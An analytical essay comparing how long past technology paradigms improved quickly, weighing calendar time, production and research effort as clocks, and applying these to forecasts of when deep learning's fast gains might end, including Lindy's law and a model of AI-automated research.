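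Records of lamps, engines, aircraft and computers allow a rough test of whether fast-gain periods have become shorter. Ten of these paradigms started improving before 1900 and eight afterwards, if steam power counts as six designs. Two of the later eight, the combined-cycle power station and the microprocessor, have lasted 65 and 55 years so far and have not clearly finished.

| Paradigms included | Number | Average fast-gain period |
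|---|---|---|
| Started before 1900 | 10 | 37 years |
| Started since 1900, finished ones only | 6 | 33 years |
| Started since 1900, with unfinished ones at their length so far | 8 | At least 40 years |

The average appears to fall if the two unfinished paradigms are left out, but rises if they are included. Vacuum tubes and separate transistors are not in the table because computer makers replaced them while both were still improving. Adding their 19 and 23 years of use would lower the last figure to about 36 years, almost the same as before 1900.

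These 18 hand-picked cases are too few to rule out a moderate change in either direction, but they are clearly inconsistent with lifetimes halving every decade. At that rate, a paradigm that began in the 1960s would have lasted less than a hundredth as long as one that began in the 1890s.

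## Whether lifetimes run on calendar time, production or research effort

The lifetimes so far have been given in years, but how long a paradigm lasts may depend more on how many units are made or how much research is done. Technologies improve because people build them, test them and think of changes, and people do far more of this in some decades than in others. If a paradigm runs out after a certain amount of work, a forecaster who applies a 40-year average to a busier field will predict a date that is too late.

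### Moore's law and Wright's law

In its general form, Moore's law makes cost depend only on the date:

cost = B · e^(−m · t)

Here t is time in years, B is the starting cost and m is the yearly rate of decline. In 1936 the aircraft engineer Theodore Wright proposed a different rule. He thought that the cost of building a given aeroplane in a given factory depended on how many the factory had already built:

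cost = C · x^(−w)

Here x is cumulative production, the number of units made so far, and C is the cost of the first one. Each doubling of x multiplies the cost by 2^(−w). Wright found that cost fell by about 20% per doubling, so w is about 0.32. Going from the 1,000th aeroplane to the 2,000th therefore cuts the cost by the same percentage as going from the 10th to the 20th. This relationship is called the experience curve, and economists often explain it as learning by doing.

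The two laws disagree about what happens when a factory closes for five years. By Moore's law the cost of the next unit keeps falling in the meantime, and by Wright's law it stays where it was. But in 1979 Devendra Sahal pointed out that the laws agree whenever production grows exponentially. Suppose that

x = A · e^(g · t)

where A is the cumulative production at the start and g is its yearly growth rate. Then t = ln(x ÷ A) ÷ g, and putting this into Moore's law gives

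cost = B · (x ÷ A)^(−m ÷ g)

This is Wright's law with w = m ÷ g. A technology that followed Moore's law exactly would also follow Wright's exactly, so a perfect fit to one law isn't evidence against the other.

The cost of solar panels, for example, fell at a rate of about 0.10 a year. Around 2010 their production was doubling roughly every three years, which makes g about 0.23. Sahal's formula then gives a w of 0.43, or a 26% fall in cost each time production doubles. An analyst could report the same history as steady progress over time or as learning from production.

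The formula also explains why w can be very large for products whose output hardly grows, as *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) finds for milk. Even a slow fall in cost gives a high w if production grows just as slowly. If cost falls by 2% a year while cumulative production grows by 2% a year, w is 1 and cost halves with every doubling of production, which takes 35 years.

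### A forecasting contest

*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) compared how well six laws forecast costs for 62 technologies from the Performance Curve Database, each with 10 to 39 consecutive years of data on both cost and production. Three of the laws were Moore's, Wright's and a version of Wright's with a one-year lag. A fourth, from the engineer C. Goddard, makes cost depend on the current year's production because large factories are cheaper to run. The fifth combined Wright's law with Goddard's, and the sixth combined Wright's with Moore's.

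For each technology, they fitted each law to the cost data up to a past year, forecast the later costs, and compared the forecasts with the actual costs. This gave 37,745 errors to analyse, excluding those from the combination of Wright's and Moore's laws, which fitted the past well but forecast so badly that they dropped it.

The remaining five laws did almost equally well. According to their fitted error curves, a typical forecast was off by a factor of about 1.5 after ten years and almost three after 20 for all five. Wright's law was slightly more accurate than the others. Moore's was a little less accurate at long range, a difference of borderline statistical significance, and Goddard's was less accurate at short range. The differences between technologies were about ten times as large as the differences between laws.

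Sahal's formula explains the near tie. Production had grown roughly exponentially in almost every case, and the w that Nagy and colleagues measured for each technology was close to m ÷ g. They concluded that their database had too few exceptions to distinguish the two laws. A forecaster can use either law while production keeps growing at its old pace, but the choice matters when that pace changes.

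### What wartime factories showed

A good fit to Wright's law doesn't prove that production lowers cost, because lower prices also increase sales. William Nordhaus showed that this effect can produce an experience curve without any learning. Suppose cost falls by 3% a year for reasons unrelated to production, demand would grow by 7% a year at a constant price, and each 1% cut in price adds 1% to sales. Production then grows by about 10% a year, and w is 0.3. An analyst would report a 19% fall in cost per doubling, close to Wright's own figure, although production had no effect on cost.

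*Can stimulating demand drive costs down?* (Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, 2020) avoided much of this problem by studying American production in the Second World War. The armed forces ordered what they needed at the front, largely regardless of price. A War Department board wrote in 1943 that "the criterion is not low costs but victory". Production also rose, levelled off and fell within a few years, so cumulative production did not follow a smooth exponential.

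Monthly output of Ford's M-20 armoured car reached 400 in September 1943 and had dropped sharply by the following spring, yet the hours of labour per car kept falling. This counts against Goddard's law, under which costs should have risen as output fell. It does not distinguish Wright's law from Moore's, because cumulative production and time both kept increasing.

To separate the effect of production from that of time, Lafond and colleagues pooled data on many products and estimated how much of each month's change in cost was associated with growth in cumulative production and how much occurred regardless of it.

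| Data | Fall per doubling of cumulative production | Fall per month from time alone | Share of the total fall due to time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour per aircraft, ship or vehicle, 152 series | 14% | 2.2% | 33% |
| Unit costs of 523 military products | 4% | 0.4% | 60% |
| Contract prices in seven branches of the War Department | 7% | 0.4% | 54% |

They conclude that production and time each explain about half of the fall in cost. The contract prices are the weakest evidence for this, because the effect of production disappears when each branch is allowed its own time trend. The result for labour still holds when those separate trends are included.

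Products also differed widely from the average. In a separate study of the Boeing factory that built the B-17 bomber, Mishina found that productivity stopped rising when the factory cut production. Thompson found that earlier studies of wartime cargo ships had credited learning with gains that came mostly from better-equipped shipyards. "Time" in the table covers everything that did not depend on making a particular product, including research, on which Lafond and colleagues had no monthly data.

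These factories mostly made fixed designs for five years or less. That makes them a good test of how manufacturers make the same thing more cheaply, but a paradigm lasts through many designs. Magee and colleagues think that experience curves suit a single design in a single factory, and that Moore's law better describes long-term progress across designs. In fewer than half of their 28 domains, performance followed the number of patents as closely as it followed time. Some domains kept to Moore's law even though their patents did not grow exponentially. These results favour calendar time, unless patents are a poor measure of effort.

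### Progress before production, and the case of batteries

Wright's law cannot explain improvement in a technology that nobody is yet producing commercially. *Rapid improvements with no commercial production* (Funk and Magee, 2015) examined 13 technologies that improved considerably at that stage. The gains came from deliberate research in which scientists created new materials, changed the processes for making them and made features smaller. The bright blue LED had a similar history. Either research effort or calendar time could still set the pace of improvement in such cases.

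We can use lithium-ion batteries to compare calendar time, production and research effort as clocks after a product goes on sale. Ziegler and Trancik (2021), in *Re-examining rates of lithium-ion battery technology improvement and cost decline*, combined 25 price series and found that the price of storing a kilowatt-hour had fallen by about 97% since 1991. They fitted the prices from 1992 to 2016 in three ways. The last column below is the doubling time that Sahal's formula implies.

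| Clock | Fall in price | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar time | 13% a year | – |
| Cumulative number of cells sold | 20% per doubling | 1.6 years |
| Cumulative patent filings | 40% per doubling | 3.7 years |

All three fitted well, with R² between 0.88 and 0.96. A patent filing appeared twice as useful as a sale only because patents accumulated more slowly, so each doubling covered more years of falling prices.

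To find out why the cost fell, Ziegler, Song and Trancik (2021), in *Determinants of lithium-ion battery technology cost decline*, modelled a cell's cost using its materials, their prices, the charge they hold, the share wasted in manufacturing and the size of the factory. They compared typical cells of the late 1990s with those of the early 2010s and calculated how much each change had saved. Packing more charge into each cell accounted for about 38% of the fall in cost, cheaper cathode materials for 18% and lower non-material costs for 14%.

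pv magazine's *Behind the price drops in lithium-ion batteries* (2021) reports that research and development probably accounted for 54% of the fall in battery costs, economies of scale for 30% and learning by doing for only 2%. Many of the most important research results came long after the batteries went on sale.

This is strong evidence against the usual explanation of Wright's law, at least for batteries, but weaker evidence against the law itself. Companies pay for research out of sales, or in the hope of future sales, so cumulative production may still predict cost because it tracks the research budget. The difference matters to a government that wants cheaper batteries, because it could pay for the research directly.

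### Research effort and Moore's law

The best-known attempt to relate progress to research effort is by Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*. They start from a simple identity:

yearly growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" measures research effort by dividing research spending by the earnings of highly educated workers, which gives the number of researchers the money could have hired rather than a headcount. If research productivity were constant, a constant number of researchers would produce steady exponential growth.

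The number of transistors on a computer chip kept growing at about 35% a year, but by the 2010s this took 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Research productivity therefore fell by about 6.8% a year. For crop yields, it fell by about 5% a year. In the American economy as a whole, research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s while productivity growth has slowed. The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017) reports the same study's estimate that the United States must double its research effort every 13 years to keep growth constant.

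One objection is that exponential growth is a demanding standard. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* argues that it should surprise no one that going from 32 million to 64 million times the original density takes more people than going from one to two. Measured by transistors added per researcher, productivity has soared. Bloom and colleagues concede that it might be more accurate to ask whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. But their measure is the useful one for studying how long a paradigm lasts, because a period of fast gains ends when percentage gains become small.

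Others question the count of researchers. In an essay in an OECD book, Kressel agrees that doubling the number of transistors has become harder but notes that much chip research has other aims, such as saving energy. If the share of research with other aims has grown, the effort behind Moore's law rose by less than 18-fold. Researchers may also have become less productive on average because the field recruited so many of them. In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) cite Ekerdt and Wu, who find that this effect is real but temporary.

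Fort and colleagues object that growth is a poor measure of ideas. They linked patents to every American company with employees and found that patents per dollar of research rose between 1977 and 2017. In the late 1970s, a company that increased its research spending by 10% could expect about 2.6% more patents, and by the 2010s about 4.8% more. Company growth weakened only in the part that patents do not explain. This seriously challenges the claim about the whole economy, where regulation and competition also affect growth. It matters less for chips, because Bloom and colleagues measured the chips themselves, and patents prolong the paradigm only if they improve chips.

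A more basic problem is that we cannot tell from the identity whether the extra researchers were necessary. If chips would have improved by 35% a year regardless of spending, and companies had hired more researchers only because sales were growing, measured research productivity would have fallen in the same way. The economist Matt Clancy describes a similar pattern in computer vision, software that interprets images, where research effort rose about tenfold without progress visibly speeding up. This could be because each gain had become harder or because the additional work had little effect.

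Chip companies treated Moore's law as a schedule, which is some reason to think the steady calendar trend existed only because effort kept rising to maintain it.

### Converting between the clocks

A more general equation allows for both possibilities. The economist Charles Jones proposed it in 1995, and Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* writes it as

growth rate of A = θ × A^(−β) × E^λ

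A is the level of the technology, E is the research effort per year and θ is a constant. The exponent β describes how quickly further gains get harder, and λ describes how much it helps to have more people working at the same time.

If λ is 1, time drops out of the equation, and A^β rises linearly with cumulative effort. A thousand researchers then achieve in one year what a hundred achieve in ten. If λ is 0, progress depends only on time, however many researchers there are. Most fields are presumably somewhere in between.

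When effort and technology both grow steadily, each doubling of effort produces λ ÷ β doublings of the technology. Epoch AI estimates this ratio at about 0.25 for the American economy and 0.83 for the chess program Stockfish. Bloom and colleagues had earlier found 0.32 for the economy. The ratio for chips works out to about five, since transistor counts doubled roughly 21 times while effort doubled just over four times. But steady growth reveals only the ratio. A field with a λ of 1 and a β of 0.2 would produce the same record as one with a λ of 0.5 and a β of 0.1, so such a record can't show which clock applies.

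If cumulative effort is the right clock, converting a lifetime into years is simple:

lifetime in years = number of doublings available × years per doubling

A paradigm that ends after ten doublings of cumulative effort lasts 50 years if effort doubles every five years and ten years if it doubles every year. The middle column below applies the formula. The last column assumes that each doubling also involves at least two years of building and testing, however many people work on it.

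| Effort doubles every | Lifetime if only effort counts | Lifetime with a two-year minimum per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 100 years | 100 years |
| 5 years | 50 years | 50 years |
| 2 years | 20 years | 20 years |
| 1 year | 10 years | 20 years |
| 6 months | 5 years | 20 years |

Chip research effort doubled about once a decade, so four doublings took about 40 years. A field whose effort doubled every year, closer to the recent pace in AI, would double four times in about four years.

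A paradigm lasts longer in calendar time if growth in effort stops. Suppose effort doubles every year for five years and then stays constant. The paradigm has used five of its ten doublings, but the other five take about 45 years, because each requires twice as much work as the one before. Its total lifetime is then about 50 years, the same as if effort had doubled every five years throughout. Progress would slow sharply in year five, and an observer could easily conclude that the paradigm was exhausted when effort had only stopped growing.

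If lifetimes run on research effort, a paradigm's lifetime in years depends on how fast that effort grows, not on how large it is. Far more people do research now than in 1900, but if the effort behind each new paradigm grows at about the same percentage rate as before, lifetimes in years would stay about the same. This is one reason why the roughly constant fast-gain periods since the nineteenth century do not settle whether lifetimes run on calendar time or research effort.

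### What extra effort cannot speed up

Some work takes a fixed amount of time. A large chip factory takes several years to build and equip, and engineers cannot confirm that a new process works until the factory is running. Designers of power stations want to know how strong a steel will be after 100,000 hours under load, which is more than 11 years. They can test samples for a shorter time and extrapolate, but they may miss damage that develops slowly. Battery makers face the same choice when they promise that a cell will last 15 years.

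Other delays arise because one step needs the result of another. For example, when new lithography tools still lacked a suitable resist, more work on the lenses would not have helped. Adding people to a research team, like adding cores to a processor, cannot speed up steps that must follow one another.

More effort can still shorten some of these waits indirectly. A company can build two factories at once, or test five materials in parallel without knowing which will work. Better simulations can replace some physical tests. These methods usually waste some effort, which a λ below 1 represents. Epoch AI warns that its equation may overstate how far research labour alone can speed up software progress, because experiments also need computing power.

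### Evidence that would identify the clock

When production and research effort both grow smoothly for decades, even very precise data cannot show whether a paradigm's lifetime depends on calendar time, production or research effort. Telling them apart requires cases in which the three stop moving together.

| What happens | If time is the clock | If production is the clock | If research is the clock |
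|---|---|---|---|
| Production jumps, research stays the same | No change | Faster progress | No change |
| Research jumps, production stays the same | No change | No change | Faster progress |
| Both stop for five years | Progress continues | Progress stops | Progress stops |

Solar power could provide a test of whether costs follow production or calendar time. Nagy and colleagues noted that if the growth of solar production suddenly sped up, Wright's law would predict a faster fall in cost and Moore's law would not. A subsidy that raised production in many countries would be better evidence than a boom caused by falling prices, because in such a boom the fall in prices would be driving production.

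Many performance records stalled during the Second World War, and the human altitude record stalled after the Apollo flights, so time alone did not produce progress in these fields. However, a technology with thousands of developers may depend less on any one budget than records set by a few expensive projects.

The delay between a jump in research spending and faster progress would also help measure the time that extra spending can't shorten. If spending triples and progress speeds up within months, the field's pace depends almost entirely on research effort. If progress repeatedly takes three or four years to speed up, that interval is probably the time needed to build equipment and finish experiments. Analysts would need yearly figures for research spending on a single technology, starting before its first sale, and most performance records don't include them.

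## What the historical durations imply for deep learning

Deep learning's fast gains could end in two ways. AI could almost stop improving while neural networks remained the best method available, much as happened with household lamps after 1920. Or a different kind of AI could take over while neural networks were still improving, as transistors took over from vacuum tubes. These would probably happen at different times, and people who predict the end of deep learning often don't say which they mean.

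Analysts also disagree about what is ending. Most current systems use the transformer, a network design that Google researchers published in 2017. Developers have since added training on human feedback, which helped turn language models into chatbots, and reasoning, in which a model works through a problem at length before it answers. By Sood and Tellis's rule, all three are component or design innovations, because the models still learn by adjusting the numbers in a many-layered network. The current paradigm is nine years old if it began with the transformer, and 14 if it began with deep learning's breakthrough in image recognition in 2012.

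### Earlier forecasts

Hao (2019), in *We analyzed 16,625 papers to figure out where AI is headed next*, published in MIT Technology Review, suggested that deep learning might soon lose its dominance. She tracked the words in AI papers from 1993 to 2018 and described the field's history as a series of techniques that each dominated for ten years. Neural networks led in the late 1950s and the 1960s, and symbolic methods and hand-written rules in the 1970s and 1980s. Two statistical methods followed, Bayesian networks and then support vector machines, before neural networks returned in the 2010s. The computer scientist Pedro Domingos told her that the 2020s should be no different. Robitzki, in *The Era of Deep Learning Is Coming to an End*, repeated the idea under a much more confident headline.

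The evidence that each method dominates for about ten years is weaker than it looks, partly because dividing history into decades makes every method appear to last that long. The papers Hao analyzed cover only the last three decades, and she reports that several methods competed steadily through two of them. She also measured what researchers wrote about, not how fast any method improved. According to TechTarget, MIT Technology Review suggested in 2026 that large language models might be followed by more large language models.

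Later in 2019, Domingos gave a longer estimate in Axios' *A reality check for AI hubris*, predicting that deep learning alone could drive another 20 years of advances, until about 2039. This is compatible with his earlier prediction, because a method can keep producing advances after most researchers have moved on. The venture capitalist Frank Chen had guessed 40 years in 2018, or until 2058. Axios gives no calculation for either estimate. Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for AI, said the data supported continued success but it was impossible to tell how far that success would go.

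In 2022 Epoch AI made a narrower forecast, about computing power. The amount used to train leading models had doubled about every six months since 2010, compared with about every 20 months before that. Epoch AI estimated how long developers could afford to continue. The amount they spend has to grow each year by

growth in spending = growth in computing power ÷ growth in computing power per dollar

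If the computing power used in training doubles every six months, it grows fourfold a year. If computing power per dollar takes 12 years to rise tenfold, it grows by a factor of 1.21 a year, so spending has to grow by a factor of 3.3 a year. A developer who spent $10 million on a training run in 2022 would have to spend about $140 billion on one in 2030.

| Time for computing power per dollar to rise tenfold | Yearly growth in spending needed | How long six-month doublings last | Epoch AI's weight |
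|---|---|---|---|
| 12 years | 3.3-fold | 8 years, to 2030 | 75% |
| 7 years | 2.9-fold | 12 years, to 2034 | 20% |
| 4 years | 2.2-fold | 18 years, to 2040 | 5% |

Specialised chips account for about three of the 12 years in the middle scenario and six of the 18 in the longest. The weighted average is a little over nine years, which gives a date of 2031. None of these dates has arrived, but one input can be checked. AI chips' performance per dollar has doubled about every 2.5 years since the early 2010s, or grown tenfold in about eight years, which is closest to the rate assumed in the middle scenario. The forecast leaves out better algorithms, so AI could keep improving quickly for some time after growth in computing power slows.

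Forecasters have so far mostly underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated it the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. In March 2025, Todd had argued that four sources of progress would keep working through 2028: larger base models, reinforcement learning, more computing time per question, and software that lets models act as agents. All four were still working in October 2026.

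### Whether progress is already slowing

The main statistical case for a slowdown uses data from METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), which tests AI systems. METR measures each model's time horizon, which is how long a person takes to do software tasks that the model completes half the time. GPT-4's time horizon was four minutes. METR found that time horizons had grown exponentially since 2019. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) fits an S-curve to the same data. It dates the start of the slowdown in base models' gains to around September 2024 and expects gains from reasoning to start slowing soon, after which progress would plateau.

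The ceiling of an S-curve is hard to estimate early. On a logistic curve with ceiling K, performance f grows at a yearly rate of

k × (1 − f ÷ K)

where k is the initial rate. When performance reaches 1% of the ceiling, the rate has fallen by only 1%, and at 10% of the ceiling by only 10%. Ordinary noise hides changes that small. The rate falls by half only at the midpoint, so an analyst with mostly earlier data can fit very different ceilings almost equally well.

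Astral Codex Ten reports that the next model released after this analysis did not follow the predicted curve. *Position*, a version of the argument for a 2026 machine learning conference, describes its goal as showing how fragile the exponential forecasts are, which is more modest and easier to defend than making a rigorous forecast of its own. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) also questions METR's chart and estimates the time horizons with different statistical models. The chart has no data after Claude Mythos in May 2026.

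Other comparisons suggest a pace somewhat below the fastest predictions. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked their own scenario, in which AI advances extremely fast from 2025 to 2027. Measurable progress was at about 65% of the scenario's pace in early 2026, which is far from a plateau, and a preliminary update in July raised the figure to about 75%.

Some well-known doubts about scaling concern a different question from how long deep learning will last. *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble* cites a 2025 survey in which 76% of AI experts thought scaling was unlikely to lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do intellectual work as well as people can. It also cites Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, who declared the age of scaling over. Even if the experts are right about AGI, deep learning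 could still improve for decades, just as filament lamps improved for 40 years without approaching the efficiency of an LED.

The choice of metric matters here too. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that in six months the best models went from struggling to beat a difficult strategy game to winning more than 90% of attempts at its basic level. But when Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. These results are compatible because the first measures improvement over time and the second measures performance at one point. Only repeated work tests would show whether performance on those tasks is rising as quickly.

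### Lindy's law

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, tried in two posts in May 2026 to estimate how long AI progress would last without assuming any knowledge of how AI works. He used Lindy's law, the rule of thumb that something of unknown lifetime will last about as long again as it already has. The reasoning starts with an observer who arrives at a random moment in a process's life. A process of age a will last at least t more years only if the observer has arrived in the first a ÷ (a + t) of its life. Since every moment is equally likely, the chance of this is

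a ÷ (a + t)

Alexander's example is a geyser with a sign showing the time since its last eruption. If the last eruption was ten minutes ago, the formula gives an 86% chance of another within the next hour. If it was 100,000 years ago, the chance is about one in 880 million.

Setting the formula to one half gives t = a, so the median remaining life equals the present age. Setting it to three quarters gives t = a ÷ 3, so there is a one in four chance that the process ends within a further third of its present age. There is also a one in four chance that it lasts more than another three times its present age. The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott applied this reasoning to the Berlin Wall in 1969, when it was eight years old. He gave even odds that it would stand for between 2.7 and 24 more years, and it fell 20 years later.

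The mean remaining life is infinite. Adding up the survival chances over the next T years gives

a × ln(1 + T ÷ a)

which grows without limit as T increases. Alexander writes that a process will continue "on average" about as long as it already has, but this is true only of the median.

In his post on S-curves, Scott Alexander starts from 2019, a common date for the start of large-scale training, and gets a median of seven more years for the current trend. The chance that it lasts less than two more years is 1 − 7 ÷ 9, or 22%. In Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, he asks how soon researchers will find something as important as deep learning or the transformer. He dates deep learning from 2010 and gets a median wait of 16 years, with a one in four chance of about five years or less. For the transformer, the median is nine years, with a one in four chance of three years or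 less.

The answer depends on the starting date.

| Start | What began | Median remaining life | One in four chance of ending within | Chance of lasting ten more years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | Backpropagation became widely known | 40 years, to 2066 | 13 years | 80% |
| 2010 | Alexander's date for deep learning | 16 years, to 2042 | 5 years | 62% |
| 2012 | Breakthrough in image recognition | 14 years, to 2040 | 5 years | 58% |
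| 2017 | Transformer | 9 years, to 2035 | 3 years | 47% |
| 2019 | Large-scale training | 7 years, to 2033 | 2 years | 41% |

Backpropagation is still the standard method for training neural networks, so 1986 is a reasonable starting date for the working principle. But neural networks lagged behind other methods for years afterward, so the 40 years since 1986 have not been a single period of fast gains. The best starting date for fast gains is 2012, when Geoffrey Hinton's team won an image-recognition contest by more than ten percentage points, as Hao describes.

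Alexander uses the same formula to estimate when a trend will end and when a successor will arrive, although these often happened at very different times for past technologies. He can do this because the formula uses no information about either event. He recommends it only for someone who is truly ignorant of the process, and admits that he does not know what its statistical assumption would mean for AI. People ask about deep learning because it is doing well, which may be more likely in the middle of its run than near the start or the end, so they are not asking at a random moment in its life.

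### Lindy's law against the record

Records of other technologies allow a rough check. The last column applies the Kaplan–Meier method to Heninger's periods of progress from AI Impacts.

| Further years | Chance by Lindy's law at age 14 | Share of past periods that reached 14 years and lasted this much longer |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 74% | 73% |
| 10 | 58% | 46% |
| 14 | 50% | 46% |
| 30 | 32% | 34% |

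The agreement is close, but only 12 periods were still under observation at 14 years, so each figure in the last column could easily be wrong by 25 or 30 percentage points. Many other rules would fit equally well. Heninger was also looking for stalls, so the past shares are probably too low for technologies in general.

The histories of lamps, engines, aircraft and computers suggest a later date. Their periods of fast gains lasted 33 to 40 years on average, depending on which cases are included. A period of that length for deep learning would end between 2045 and 2052. The averages include periods shorter than 14 years, which deep learning has already outlasted, and excluding them would push the date later still. But the averages ignore interruptions of several years, so they are compatible with a plateau in the near future.

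### If effort sets the pace

Work on AI has grown much faster than work on lamps or steam engines ever did. According to Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), training efficiency in computer vision doubled about every nine months, and it doubled about 1.4 times for each doubling in the number of researchers, so the number of researchers must have doubled roughly every 13 months. Epoch AI finds that AI computing capacity is growing 2.6-fold a year, which means it doubles about every nine months.

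Suppose that Lindy's law applies to total effort and not to years. Deep learning would then have a median of as much effort left as it has already used. If total effort doubles every D years, the chance of lasting t more years becomes

2^(−t ÷ D)

If D is one year, deep learning has a 50% chance of lasting another year and a 3% chance of lasting another five. This version has already failed badly, because training compute doubled every six months between 2012 and 2022. A forecaster who measured progress by compute in 2012 would have given deep learning about a one-in-a-million chance of lasting the decade.

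Counting doublings of effort makes more sense, because each one tends to bring a similar percentage gain. As long as effort doubles at a steady rate, the next ten doublings take as many years as the last ten, so Lindy's law gives the same estimate whether it is applied to doublings or to years. Anyone who applies a calendar estimate to deep learning is therefore assuming that effort will keep growing at its past rate.

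This pace is unlikely to hold for long, because spending can't outgrow the economy indefinitely. If developers stopped increasing their spending, their computing capacity would grow only as fast as chips improved, at about 32% a year instead of 160%. It would double about every 2.5 years instead of every nine months. Gains from computing power would slow to less than a third of their present pace, even if deep learning still had room to improve. Lifland and Kokotajlo already expect both training compute and the human research workforce to grow more slowly.

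If Epoch AI's first two scenarios are about right, the effort-based estimate is therefore that progress will slow from its present pace, but not stop, in the early 2030s. This is earlier than the 2040 median from Lindy's law with a 2012 start. The estimate would be too early if AI systems could make up for the missing growth in human effort.

### How long a successor would take

Alexander argues that a new paradigm would not delay progress much. Developers spent most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT scaling up. They now have the computing power, so a company that discovered a better method in 2030 could quickly train it at full size. He also expects companies to avoid the risk of a new paradigm while the current one still works. If scaling stopped working, he thinks they would spend a few confused months testing ideas they already had, and then continue from where they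 left off.

Many successors started improving before the older technology stalled, which supports this argument. But the historical record gives little reason to expect the search for a successor to take only a few months. Alexander's own list of landmarks has a 43-year gap between the multi-layer network of 1967 and modern deep learning. Companies sold red LEDs for decades before anyone could make a bright blue one. Existing factories help a product spread faster, but only after any missing discovery has been made.

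Researchers may also have neglected the alternatives. In 2019 Domingos told Axios that too much focus on deep learning had left other ideas unexplored, and the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio urged young researchers to try new things. If so, companies may have few well-developed alternatives to test when they need one. But the number of researchers has grown so much that even a small share of them could do more unconventional work than the field did in 2012.

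Readers of Astral Codex Ten discussed one candidate successor, continual learning, in which a model keeps changing its internal numbers as it works. Developers now usually fix these numbers before release. One reader thought companies had little reason to pursue continual learning while they replaced their models every few months, and would turn to it if scaling stalled. Another replied that companies were already working hard on every available approach, and that a continual learner might need a different kind of training from the start. The first reader's view implies that the timing depends mostly on demand, while the second's implies that it depends on a discovery that nobody can date.

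Compatibility with existing technology also affects how soon a successor catches on. In Adner and Kapoor's study, new lithography tools caught on sooner when they could use existing masks and resists. An AI paradigm that ran well on today's chips would have a similar advantage. One that needed different hardware might have to wait for new chips and the software to program them.

### Could it take seven years?

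In *AGI by 2032 is extremely unlikely*, Bouchard (2025) put the chance of AGI within seven years at well under 0.1%. Bouchard expected AGI to need a paradigm beyond language models, and thought that even if someone discovered one soon, the new paradigm was extremely unlikely to develop from a first idea into AGI in seven years.

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes replied that the rise of language models would have seemed absurd if someone had predicted it in 2018. The approach then existed in only a paper or two, and within roughly seven years people had spent hundreds of billions of dollars on it and it was solving problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. Byrnes thought a new paradigm could develop even faster, because researchers now have much more computing power, better software and far more experience with large training runs.

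Bouchard answered that language models had still not become AGI after those seven years. People who expected them to do so soon thought it would take another two to seven, for a total of 9 to 14. The commenter titotal added that existing tools suit the present paradigm, so a different one would probably meet new bottlenecks. Byrnes agreed that some tools would be useless, but pointed out that early-2010s software for handling large amounts of data had later helped deep learning.

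Bouchard and Byrnes disagreed partly about when to start counting. Bouchard mentioned the four decades between the invention of backpropagation in 1970 and the breakthrough in image recognition. Byrnes accepted that a line of research takes much longer than seven years from its first obscure paper. He was counting from the last obscure paper, after which the results are too impressive to ignore, and he suggested that the right idea might already be ten or more years old. The white LED's gestation time also depends on where the count starts. Byrnes wrote that he would not have objected if Bouchard had put the chance of a seven-year development below 20%.

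Byrnes has the better case on this narrower point. Seven years is well below Sood and Tellis's 15-year average gestation time, but the fluorescent tube went from demonstration to sale in only four years, and the transformer led to ChatGPT in five. Neither produced anything like AGI, though, and Byrnes chose the most successful example in the history of AI, so he showed that very rapid development is possible but not how often it happens.

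Some of Bouchard's evidence that language models are a dead end is also out of date. In 2025 Bouchard suggested trying to get a language model to make a new scientific discovery, and wrote that this had not happened yet. By November 2026, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) had listed two open problems in black hole physics that the model solved before its release.

### When AI does the research

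In their Forethought paper, Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden model what would happen if AI systems took over all the research that improves AI. They hold computing power constant and consider only software, meaning algorithms, data and everything else that makes AI better without more chips. Better software would supply more AI researchers, which would improve the software further. Whether this loop speeds up or slows down depends on the returns to research, r, the number of times software doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort.

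In their model, each doubling of software changes the time needed for the next one:

next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^(p × (1 ÷ r − 1))

The exponent p, which they put at about 0.3, measures how much adding parallel researchers helps. If r is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last. At their median r of 1.2, each doubling is about 3% quicker than the one before, while at an r of 0.6 each would take about 15% longer. Their range for r is 0.4 to 3.6, so they are not sure whether the loop would speed up or slow down, but they think it would probably speed up at first.

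They reach an r of 1.2 by adjusting the computer vision figure of 1.4 five times. They double it because more efficient training also produces more capable models, then raise it to about 4 to account for improvements made after the main training run. They cut it to 3 because computing power for experiments would no longer grow, to 1.7 because researchers could no longer look for easy gains at new scales of hardware, and to 1.2 because returns should have worsened by 2030. Small changes to these judgements matter. For the first adjustment, they considered factors from 1.7 to 2.5 and chose 2. If they had chosen 1.7 and kept the later steps the same, r would be almost exactly 1, and progress would at first neither speed up nor slow down.

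The model also has a ceiling, because software can't improve forever. They estimate that AI able to automate its own research would take about 10,000 times as much computation to train as a person's brain performs while they grow up and learn. They think much better data and learning algorithms could make training more efficient than human learning, and they put the total room for improvement at a factor of 10⁶ to 10¹⁶. That equals 6 to 16 years of progress at the recent rate of about tenfold a year from computing power and software together. As software approaches the ceiling, r falls by a constant amount with each doubling until it reaches zero. At their median values, r drops below 1 after about six of the roughly 37 available doublings, and progress then slows.

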